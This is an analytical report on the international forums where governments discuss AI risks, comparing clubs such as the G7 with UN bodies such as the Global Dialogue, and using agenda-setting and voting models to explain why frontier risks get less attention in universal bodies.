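# How the choice between UN bodies and smaller clubs shapes which AI risks governments act on

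## The forums where governments discuss AI risks

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in about ten international forums. The smallest is the Group of Seven (G7), a yearly round of meetings among Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. The largest is the United Nations, which has 193 member states.

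Suppose a government worries that AI systems will soon give people with little training real help in making a biological weapon. It can raise this in a club of seven rich democracies or in a UN body that includes nearly all the world's states, and no rule of international law determines which it should choose. The two groups differ in wealth, in how many AI companies they host and in what they want from the technology. Much of the debate over international AI policy is about how much this choice matters, and the strongest claim is that whoever picks the forum also sets the agenda.

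### Terms

A *forum* is any standing body, recurring meeting or negotiation in which governments discuss or set rules for AI. A *universal body* is a forum open to every state on formally equal terms. In the UN General Assembly, for example, Tuvalu and China each have one vote. A *club*, used here as a neutral term, is a forum whose members or invitees are selected by wealth, capability, shared values or the host's choice. The G7 is a club, and so is a summit whose host chooses the guests.

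A forum's *risk agenda* is the list of AI dangers it takes up, in order of priority. Two forums that both name cyberattacks and job losses have different risk agendas if one gives priority to cyberattacks and the other to job losses.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier risks* are the large-scale dangers these systems pose, chiefly misuse for weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. The *AI divide* is the gap between countries in the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to build, use and govern AI. Investment figures give a rough idea of its size. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France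 and Germany combined. Africa's share is barely visible on the paper's chart of venture capital for 2024. *Capacity-building* is diplomats' term for helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions that AI requires.

### From the OECD principles to December 2026

Most of the forums are recent, and several began within months of each other.

- May 2019: The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. It revised them in 2024.
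- November 2021: UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- May 2023: G7 leaders opened the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI. A code of conduct for AI developers followed in October.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.
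- March and July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopted an AI resolution sponsored by the United States and then one sponsored by China. Each country supported the other's text, as Kerry and colleagues note.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature. In the same month UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI.
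- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems.
- July 2025: Leaders of BRICS, a group that Brazil, Russia, India and China began and that South Africa and others later joined, issued a statement on AI governance. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported.
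- August 2025: The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the panel and the dialogue.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time, in Geneva. Ten days later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).
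- November 2026: China ratified the WAICO agreement.

As of December 2026, a second Global Dialogue was scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, and a fifth AI summit was planned for Geneva that year.

### Who may join, what they may discuss and how they decide

No treaty ranks these forums or divides the work among them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for a central regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues think this is premature and prefer a "distributed network of networks" in which different groups of states take on different tasks. The table lists the current rules.

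| Forum | Who may join | What it may discuss | How it decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | Club: 38 states, which admit new members unanimously; the Partnership also includes some non-members, such as India and Brazil | Economic and social policy, AI included | Consensus | Non-binding principles, data, policy studies |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Club: seven states and the EU | Advanced AI systems; G7 leaders can widen or narrow the subject | Consensus | Guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers |
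| AI summit series | Club: the governments, companies and researchers that the host invites | Whatever the host puts on the programme | No vote; each government chooses whether to sign | Declarations, company pledges, support for an international scientific report |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Club: institutes from nine countries and the EU | Methods for testing advanced AI | Consensus among the institutes | Technical guidance |
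| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Club: the Council's 46 members, the EU, states that took part in the negotiations, others by invitation | Effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law; national defence is outside its scope | States negotiate a text, then each decides whether to ratify | A treaty, binding on the states that ratify it |
| UNESCO | Universal: UN members by right, other states by vote | Education, science, culture and communication, including the ethics of AI | Majority vote on recommendations | A non-binding Recommendation |
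| UN General Assembly | Universal: 193 states | Any matter within the UN Charter, military AI included | One vote per state; simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often no vote at all | Non-binding resolutions |
| Global Dialogue, with the Scientific Panel | Universal: 193 states, alongside companies, researchers and civil society; the Panel has 40 experts | Seven themes, outside the military domain | No vote; two Co-Chairs write a summary | The Co-Chairs' summary and a yearly scientific report |
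| BRICS | Club: Brazil, Russia, India, China and the countries admitted since, South Africa first | Whatever the leaders choose | Consensus | Joint declarations |
| WAICO | Any state, with the approval of WAICO's Council | Civilian AI | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of members present and voting | Planned: training, matching of supply with demand, common standards |

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate initiative to put the OECD principles into practice. Its members merged it with the OECD's AI work in 2024, so references to it as an independent body are out of date.

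At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network of institutes dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and adopted the longer name in the table, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their subject is narrow, as shown by their first joint guidance document, which they completed in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make different testers' results comparable, and "capability elicitation", which means drawing out the most that a model can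 do. The institutes wrote the guidance for independent testing organisations, and it places no duty on governments or AI companies.

WAICO is the hardest of the ten to classify. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the founding agreement article by article, finds no criteria for membership. Any state may apply, and the Council, on which the existing members sit, approves or refuses the application. Its rules come close to those of a universal body, but its actual membership is much narrower. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European standards project in China, listed 37 members in August 2026: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list included no G7 or EU countries and did not include India. Kenya is the only country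 that belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes.

WAICO's quorum is two-thirds of its members, and its Council must exhaust every effort at consensus before it votes. Members fund the organisation through yearly contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The Council may also accept funds from companies and individuals if they do not distort the organisation's purposes. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so WAICO could legally begin work with only three members, which worries Magliveras.

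It is unclear whether that threshold had been reached by December 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to do so. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian news site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The same article gives that date as the start of the agreement itself, which would require a third ratification, but it does not name one. Delegates have nonetheless held a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official spoke at length about military AI despite the organisation's civilian remit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized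 department on AI ethics*.

### Resolution 79/325

A four-page resolution set the design of the newest UN forum. Governments had promised a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact but had left open what either would do. Diplomats in New York negotiated the details from January to August 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 26 August without a vote.

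The resolution gives the Global Dialogue an overall purpose, which is to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides between and within countries. Under that heading come seven themes:

1. safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
2. gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to high-performance computing;
3. the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
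4. the interoperability of governance approaches, that is, whether one country's rules can work alongside another's;
5. human rights;
6. transparency, accountability and human oversight;
7. open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Frontier risks have no theme of their own, so a delegation that wants to discuss these risks would most naturally raise them under the themes of safe and secure systems or human oversight.

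The Assembly confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", a limit that appears in the preamble but not in the operative paragraphs. It was added late in the drafting, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates the addition to 24 June 2025. The exclusion concerns AI for military purposes, so on a plain reading it does not cover a private person who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a company that loses control of its own system. The Assembly handles military AI through separate resolutions.

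By design, the Dialogue meets only once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a UN conference that is already scheduled. The UN Secretariat must support it from existing resources, and travel money for delegates from developing countries depends on donations. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write up the discussion afterwards. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations, more than 3,000 people attended, delegations came from 163 countries, and the organisers grouped the seven themes into four clusters to keep the discussions coherent and manageable.

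The UN describes the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum", though the resolution does not use that phrase. Governments do not bargain over a final text, and the Co-Chairs' summary is not binding and does not formally represent the participants' views. The UN presents this as a way to let every country take part on an equal footing. However, the resolution requires the Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to hold consultations among governments in 2027 "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These consultations are to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The second round may therefore involve some bargaining over wording, unlike the first.

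The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and UN staff may not serve. Each year the Panel must give the Dialogue one report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may say how likely or severe a danger is but may not tell governments what to do about it.

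The Panel and the Dialogue are not yet permanent. The Assembly may decide during the review of the Compact whether they continue on their present terms.

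## How membership, remit and voting rules select risks

Suppose a government goes to a forum to get other states to treat AI help with biological weapons as an urgent danger. It needs members who share the concern, a remit that covers the subject, a place on the draft agenda and evidence that the other members trust. It then has to get a text adopted under the forum's decision rule, and the text has to give someone a reason to act. The forum can drop the issue at any of these steps, often without anyone arguing that it is unimportant.

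### Mobilization of bias and non-decisions

Political scientists developed the general idea in the early 1960s while studying American parties and towns. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semi-Sovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) observed that a society contains far more possible conflicts than its politics can handle. He drew the electorate as a circle and divided it with a line, then with a different one. Each line produces a different majority, different allies and a different subject of dispute, although no voter has moved. People's allies on one line are their opponents on the other, so they cannot easily fight along both at once, and the conflicts compete with each other.

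The same thing happens with states and AI. The United States and China are on the same side if states are divided by whether they have leading AI companies, but on opposite sides if liberal democracies are separated from one-party states.

Institutions affect which of these lines people can fight over. Schattschneider compared them to the rules of football, which allow some kinds of violence and penalise others, and wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias". By bias he meant a built-in preference for some conflicts over others, which can exist without prejudice or bad faith. In his account, a sure way to contain a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with the power to do anything about it. He thought every political system had to favour some conflicts, because one that took up every tension would destroy itself. If he is right, universal bodies and clubs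 both have a bias of this kind.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz borrowed Schattschneider's phrase and looked at what happens before anyone votes. They used "non-decision" for cases where prevailing values, the rules of the game, power relations or force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that someone has to decide. This differs from a decision not to act, such as the one diplomats made in June 2025 when they limited the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The successive drafts record that decision. But when a delegation leaves military AI out of its speech because the subject would be out of order, nobody decides anything and there may be no record.

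In a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale, school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that most of the town's leaders were not professionals and that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes something similar among states. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided even discussing trade measures because they feared a clash with the World Trade Organization's powerful rules.

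Bachrach and Baratz concede the objection that nobody can observe something that did not happen, but they reply that a researcher can observe the unspoken grievance and the rules that discourage people from voicing it. For an AI forum, useful evidence would be a danger that a government regulates at home or raises elsewhere but never mentions in the forum. *Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) makes the more damaging criticism that the concept of a non-decision does not distinguish covert control by particular people from the general effect of institutions. An agenda alone does not show whether a danger is missing because a host struck it out, because the rules discouraged members from raising it, or because no member cared, in which case there was no grievance and therefore no non-decision.

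### Who is in the room

Member states bring their own priorities to a forum. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each state has one top priority, and each forum adopts the most common top priority among its members.

| Top priority | Club of 7 | Universal body of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | 4 states (57%) | 15 states (8%) |
| Human rights | 2 states (29%) | 48 states (25%) |
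| AI divide | 1 state (14%) | 130 states (67%) |

The club's top agenda item is frontier risks, while the universal body's is the AI divide. The club's seven members also belong to the universal body and want the same things there, so the top item differs even though no state's priorities have changed. The 130 states could also win a two-thirds vote, which requires 129 votes if all 193 states take part.

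There is some reason to expect a lopsided distribution in reality too. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University policy brief, cite a report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which found that more than 150 countries have no AI computing centres. Their governments have an obvious motive to put access first, but they might worry more about faked election videos or lost jobs, so the figure doesn't show what they want. Camelli and de Mooij also count 118 countries that take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance, so a danger that concerns only those countries has no government to raise it in any club.

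The length of a body's agenda can matter as much as its membership, because a longer agenda leaves room for states' second choices. If the 178 states outside the frontier-risk group all ranked frontier risks second, every state would have them among its top two priorities. A universal body with time for two subjects would then have good reason to include them, while one with time for a single subject would leave them out.

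Poorer states also have less of a voice than their formal membership suggests. About 30 UN members sent no delegation to the first Global Dialogue. Cihon and colleagues note that when many institutions share a subject, each state has to spread its money and staff across them, which is hardest for states with few resources. A ministry with two AI officials cannot follow ten forums, and if both are at a summit on frontier risks, neither is available to draft a UN proposal on computing power.

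### Whether the remit admits the risk

Some remits exclude a subject outright, so a body may be able to address only part of a risk. The Global Dialogue's civilian remit, for example, covers a cyberattack by a criminal gang but not the same attack by an army.

More often, the remit covers a subject without naming it. The seven themes of resolution 79/325, for example, leave room for frontier risks but don't mention them. To raise biological weapons there, our government would have to present them as one example of unsafe AI, alongside unreliable medical software and anything else other delegations raise under the safety theme.

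Disputes over definitions can delay action on a risk for years. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms. Negotiators struggled to agree on what such a weapon is and, at the time of the article, had only a preliminary working definition. A government that dislikes where talks are heading can stall them by repeatedly disputing the definition, without having to oppose the goal. The same tactic would work on frontier AI, since the set of most capable systems changes with each new release.

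The breadth of a remit also affects which risks get attention. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish horizontal regulation, which covers several policy areas, from vertical regulation, which covers one area or application. The OECD principles are horizontal, so almost any risk fits under them, but each has to share attention with all the others. Members of the network of testing institutes can spend all their time measuring advanced models, but they have little occasion to discuss who can afford those models.

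A determined government can get around an unhelpful remit. According to Tallberg and colleagues, states can reinterpret existing rules to cover AI, add provisions to them, or write a new framework. In 2015, parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic amended it to add provisions relevant to self-driving vehicles. In our case, the government could argue that the existing ban on biological weapons already obliges states to prevent AI systems from helping to make them. These approaches require lawyers, time and the agreement of other parties, so remits are a weaker barrier for well-staffed governments than for others.

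### Who drafts the agenda

At a summit, the host does most of the work of turning the remit into a list of topics. At the Global Dialogue, two Co-Chairs appointed by the President of the General Assembly do this. Companies, researchers and charities attend both, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments still have the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out agreements. Natorski drew on public documents and on his own attendance at UN meetings and at summits on military AI. An AI company or a group of scientists therefore usually needs a government to take up its concern.

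Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the drafter can gain in local referendums on public spending. A school board proposes a budget, which voters can accept or reject but cannot amend. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level that the law fixes in advance. In Oregon, each school district's fall-back rose by 6% a year from a base tied to its 1916 spending, regardless of what its schools currently cost. Voters compare the board's proposal with this fall-back, so a very low fall-back lets the board obtain more spending than most of them would ideally choose.

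Romer and Rosenthal assumed a board that wants the largest possible budget. With a small change, their model also covers a chair who wants a particular result. This second example, again with invented numbers, uses a scale from 0, where a forum gives all its attention to the AI divide, to 10, where it gives all its attention to frontier risks. The status quo is 2. The median member, who has as many members above it as below, has an ideal of 5. Each member prefers points closer to its own ideal and votes yes if the proposal and the status quo are equally close. A majority decides, and only the chair may make a proposal.

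The median member's ideal is 5, which is 3 points from the status quo of 2, so it accepts anything from 2 to 8. Members with ideals above 5 also prefer 8 to 2, which gives 8 a majority. A chair whose ideal is 9 therefore proposes 8 and gets it, while a chair whose ideal is 4 proposes 4 and gets it. In general, if the status quo *q* lies below the median *m*, the highest point that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. A chair who wants to move above the status quo gets the lower of that limit and its own ideal.

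| Status quo | What the median member accepts | Result with a chair at 9 | Result with a chair at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 4 |

With the status quo at 2, changing the chair moves the result by 4 points, even though the members and the voting rule stay the same. The chair at 9 takes the whole gain, because a result of 8 is as far from the median member's ideal as 2 was. The further the status quo is below the median, the more this chair can gain. If the status quo is at or above the median, the chair at 9 can do no better than leave it alone.

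Membership still limits the chair. If the median member's ideal were 3, a chair at 9 could move the outcome only to 4 from the same status quo. A government that wants more attention for frontier risks would do better to chair a club whose members already lean towards that priority than a universal body whose members do not. This supports a modest version of the claim that whoever picks the forum sets the agenda. The choice of forum determines who the median member is and how much freedom the chair has, which together set the range of possible results.

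A chair's record of successful proposals can overstate the chair's power. The chair at 9 asks for 8 because 9 would fail. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the political theorist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" with a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All of the president's proposals become law, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. A summit host whose declarations always get signed may likewise have removed what governments would reject.

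The chair's advantage also depends on the ban on amendments. If members can amend freely and a majority decides, the text ends up at 5 whoever chairs. The chair may still keep the subject off the agenda. A chair at 3 would want to do that, since the status quo of 2 is closer to 3 than 5 is. The take-it-or-leave-it version fits a summit host who circulates a nearly finished declaration. It fits resolution 79/325 poorly, because delegations spent about eight months revising that text.

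Romer and Rosenthal list other simplifications in their 1978 model. It has one vote and complete information, with no coalitions or vote trading. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), takes up uncertain turnout and a series of elections. The 1978 model leaves out the bargains diplomats can make because they meet the same colleagues year after year on many subjects. For example, a delegation may well accept a paragraph on frontier risks in return for support on training funds.

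The scale rests on the strong assumption that any attention to frontier risks comes at the expense of the AI divide. This is roughly true of a two-day meeting, where an hour on one subject is an hour less for the other. It is less true of a written text, where an extra paragraph on one subject takes little away from the other. It is false for some policies. When a public institute in a developing country learns to test AI models, the country gains skills and someone is more likely to notice a dangerous capability. Schattschneider's argument that conflicts compete was about alliances of voters, which are harder to combine than items in a work programme.

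### Which experts supply the evidence

A government that raises a danger without published evidence will be told that the danger is speculative. The UN's Scientific Panel summarises existing research, so it depends on what others have chosen to study and publish. Much of the evidence on frontier risks comes from tests on advanced models, and Camelli and de Mooij note that many states have no facilities for safety testing. These states have to rely on findings from foreign companies and institutes, whose motives they may doubt. If an AI system does harm mainly in countries with few researchers, the panel may have little literature to summarise.

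Cihon and colleagues also note that specialists in machine learning are scarce, and that when several forums work on the same subject, each has to find its own. One central body would need fewer specialists, but lobbyists could concentrate on it. As an example, they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Spreading the work over many bodies only partly protects against this, because powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to all of them.

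Expert evidence can also change what governments want, whereas the club and the universal body in the first example had fixed priorities. Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority, which they distinguish from power. People give way to power because they fear a penalty, but they accept authority because the message seems reasonable in terms of their own values. A report on biological misuse could have this effect on a health ministry that had never thought of AI as its concern.

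In the first example, frontier risks would come first in the universal body only if 58 of the 130 states that care most about the AI divide changed their top priority. In the club, frontier risks would lose first place if two of the four states that favour them switched to human rights. Each shift involves about 30% of the members, but two governments are far easier to persuade than 58. Discussion, or an election in one or two countries, can therefore reorder a club's priorities much faster.

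### What the decision rule lets through

Many forums decide by consensus, which in its strict form lets any member block a change. In the third illustrative example, the scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the status quo is still 2, with members' ideals spread from 1 to 9. Moving the text up to 3 would take it further from the member whose ideal is 1, who would object. Moving it down to 1 would take it further from every member whose ideal is 2 or more, and they would object. No change passes, although a majority of the same members would have accepted 8 if the median ideal were 5. Any status quo between 1 and 9 would produce the same deadlock.

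Members whose views are closer together can agree on change by consensus. Suppose a club has ideals from 5 to 9 and the same status quo of 2. The member at 5 accepts anything up to 8, and so do all the others, so the club can move as far as 8 without objection. The larger group is stuck because it needs consensus and its members' views are widely spread. Adding members can widen that spread but never narrow it.

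Drafters of consensus texts usually escape the deadlock by listing every concern without ranking them. When a text mentions frontier risks, human rights and the AI divide side by side, every delegation has a passage to show at home, and none has to accept another's order of priority. The seven themes of resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, fit this pattern. A government worried about biological weapons may find that risk in the final text, but with no more weight than a dozen others.

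Long lists can have other causes, though. AI has many uses and can do many kinds of harm, so a careful drafter might name them all even if no member had a veto. Camelli and de Mooij propose a roadmap for the Global Dialogue with six parts:

- a framework for testing frontier models;
- a declaration on reliable information;
- access to computing power, data and skills;
- guidelines for AI in public administration;
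- a mechanism to make national rules compatible;
- options for coordinating the institutions themselves.

They did not rank the six. No delegation could veto their brief, but they wrote it to address gaps that member states had identified, which also naturally produces an unranked list.

Consensus is also looser in practice than in the model. A text can pass without a vote when some members dislike it but prefer not to object alone. If the member at 1 will accept a loss of one point to avoid objecting alone, the text can move from 2 to 3. Pressure to agree can also silence people earlier, as it helped to do in Springdale. The General Assembly's rules allow majority votes, so a government with an unpopular concern can force a vote. But a heavy defeat on the record may harm its cause more than silence would.

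Small groups also fail to agree. Cihon and colleagues recount that Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and that negotiations moved to the OECD after the proposal was rejected at the G7 in 2019. They also give figures from trade talks that suggest larger groups take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay.

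### What form the output takes

Including a danger in a forum's final text does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Tallberg and colleagues place international rules on a spectrum from hard law, such as treaties, to soft law, such as guidelines, declarations and codes of conduct. Most AI forums produce soft law, which suits some problems better than others. A joint statement may be enough to get willing institutes to share their testing methods, but it cannot oblige a reluctant company to test a model for biological misuse before release, and it cannot pay for a computing centre in a country that has none. A subject can therefore top a forum's agenda for years with little action taken on it.

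The Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, is a precedent. Cihon and colleagues note that it discusses several issues that cut across institutions but has no mandate to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. Participants can argue there but, as in Schattschneider's account, no agency has the power to act on the result.

The voting models also explain less about soft law. Romer and Rosenthal's voters decided how much tax they would pay, whereas a government that signs a declaration usually commits no money and changes no law. It may therefore sign a text whose priorities it does not share, or refuse one because it has quarrelled with the host. Even if one could place a declaration at 8 on the scale, national budgets and laws might remain at 2. Such a gap is more likely because states keep control over implementation, as Natorski found.

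The Co-Chairs could stress frontier risks in their summary of the Global Dialogue more than most delegations would like, without obliging any delegation to act. They will have less freedom in the 2027 consultations, where delegations will be able to block proposed priorities they dislike.

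## What clubs and universal bodies have written about AI risks

The forums' texts only partly support the idea that membership, remit and voting rules determine which risks a forum addresses. On that view, clubs of rich countries should write more about frontier risks, and universal bodies more about the AI divide. The G7 wrote the most detailed list of frontier risks, but the OECD, to which all seven G7 states belong, says little about them. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions within four months that put different problems first.

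### Six texts compared

| Text | Dangers named | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation, unsafe or insecure systems | Governments should invest in research, prepare workers and make their rules compatible; developers and users should manage risks |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | Seven groups, from weapons and cyberattacks to bias and disinformation | Developers should test systems before release, report incidents and secure their models, all voluntarily |
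| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (March 2024, led by the United States) | Wider digital divides, bias, unreliable information, breaches of human rights, accidents, malicious actors | States should promote testing and safeguards, stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and help developing countries |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311 (July 2024, led by China) | Chiefly the AI divide | States should share knowledge, training and technology, and keep business conditions open and fair |
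| BRICS leaders' statement (July 2025) | Chiefly unequal access; also excessive data collection | States should respect each other's sovereignty, widen access and put the UN at the centre of AI governance |
| Co-Chairs' Summary of the first Global Dialogue (2026), areas of convergence | The AI divide, harm to children, threats to human rights | Governments and others should invest, cooperate and build capacity |

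The G7 code stands out for its detail. In the first of its eleven actions, the G7 governments ask developers to look for systems that make it easier to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state actors. They also list offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The rest of the list covers bias, breaches of privacy, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could harm a whole city. An official could use the list to ask a company which of these dangers it had tested for.

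The OECD wrote its principles for almost every kind of AI system, so they mostly describe qualities a system should have, such as fairness and robustness. They come closest to addressing loss of control in a passage that members strengthened in 2024, under which people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles contain nothing as specific as the G7's passage on weapons.

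This difference between the G7 and the OECD is more likely to come from remit and timing than from wealth or values. The G7 wrote only about advanced systems, in the year after ChatGPT's release, while the OECD first wrote its principles in 2019. Wealth and values do not easily explain the difference because the two clubs have overlapping members and the G7 worked from the OECD principles. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the first Global Dialogue that the G7 had discussed the Hiroshima Process on the basis of those principles, according to the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the safety session.

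The General Assembly's 193 members adopted resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 without a vote. Resolution 78/265 includes accidents and malicious actors in a long list of possible harms. A government could cite the words on malicious actors whether it was worried about biological weapons or online fraud. Resolution 78/311 is about capacity-building and treats poorer countries' lack of skills and infrastructure as the main problem.

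BRICS is a club, but its leaders wrote a text much closer to resolution 78/311 than to the G7 code. A small, selected membership is not enough to make a group focus on frontier risks.

### The first Global Dialogue

Frontier risks had an obvious place at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 because one of its four thematic sessions covered safety. But when the organisers merged the seven themes of resolution 79/325 into four clusters, they grouped safety with the interoperability of national rules, and human oversight with human rights, according to the UN's page for the Dialogue. Safety and human oversight, the themes under which a delegation would most naturally raise frontier risks, therefore each had to share a session with another theme, while AI's social, economic, ethical and cultural implications had a session to themselves.

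The opening speeches of the safety session were mainly about interoperability. A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared national AI rules to electrical plugs, which need adapters rather than a single worldwide design. The co-chair from Costa Rica proposed, as a minimum, shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. She also connected safety to the AI divide, arguing that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages, and that models are often less safe in languages with little digital text.

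The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, did raise frontier risks. She reminded delegates that the day before, Secretary-General Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. She asked for precautionary action to address the most severe risks and protect the most vulnerable groups, such as children.

The Co-Chairs then reported four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. In short, they are:

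- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access;
- divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
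- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four is about frontier risks. The first mentions risks without specifying them, and children are the only specific group of victims mentioned. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists much the same recurring themes for the Summary as a whole: divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

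An area of convergence is a subject on which the Co-Chairs saw agreement, so delegates may have discussed frontier risks at length and disagreed. Among 163 delegations, a risk that nobody objects to including in the text has a clear advantage, and remarks to the press suggest that children's safety was such a risk. When a reporter asked what frightened them most, the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, and the Estonian Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar, both spoke about children. Tammsaar added that countries could perhaps put aside their ideological and political differences on this subject, according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

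Lack of evidence is a less convincing explanation. The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report at the start of the meeting. According to the summary in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Delegates had this evidence, even if the Panel could not tell them how to respond to it.

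The new initiatives followed a similar pattern. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a capacity-building network, and called for a global AI fund and more openness about AI's environmental effects. The FAQ lists no new initiative on his proposed baselines for frontier systems, but participants posted more than 350 commitments and announcements on a separate UN platform, and some of these may concern testing.

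Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance were also largely missing. The Dialogue's civilian remit explains the absence of warfare but not of surveillance, since police monitoring of citizens is not a military use. Many governments that use such systems took part, which makes surveillance a plausible non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, though nobody has shown that a delegation wanted to raise it and held back. Aneja and Gupta also object that the clusters put opportunities and access before safety and human rights, an order they believe assumes that more AI is always good for poor countries.

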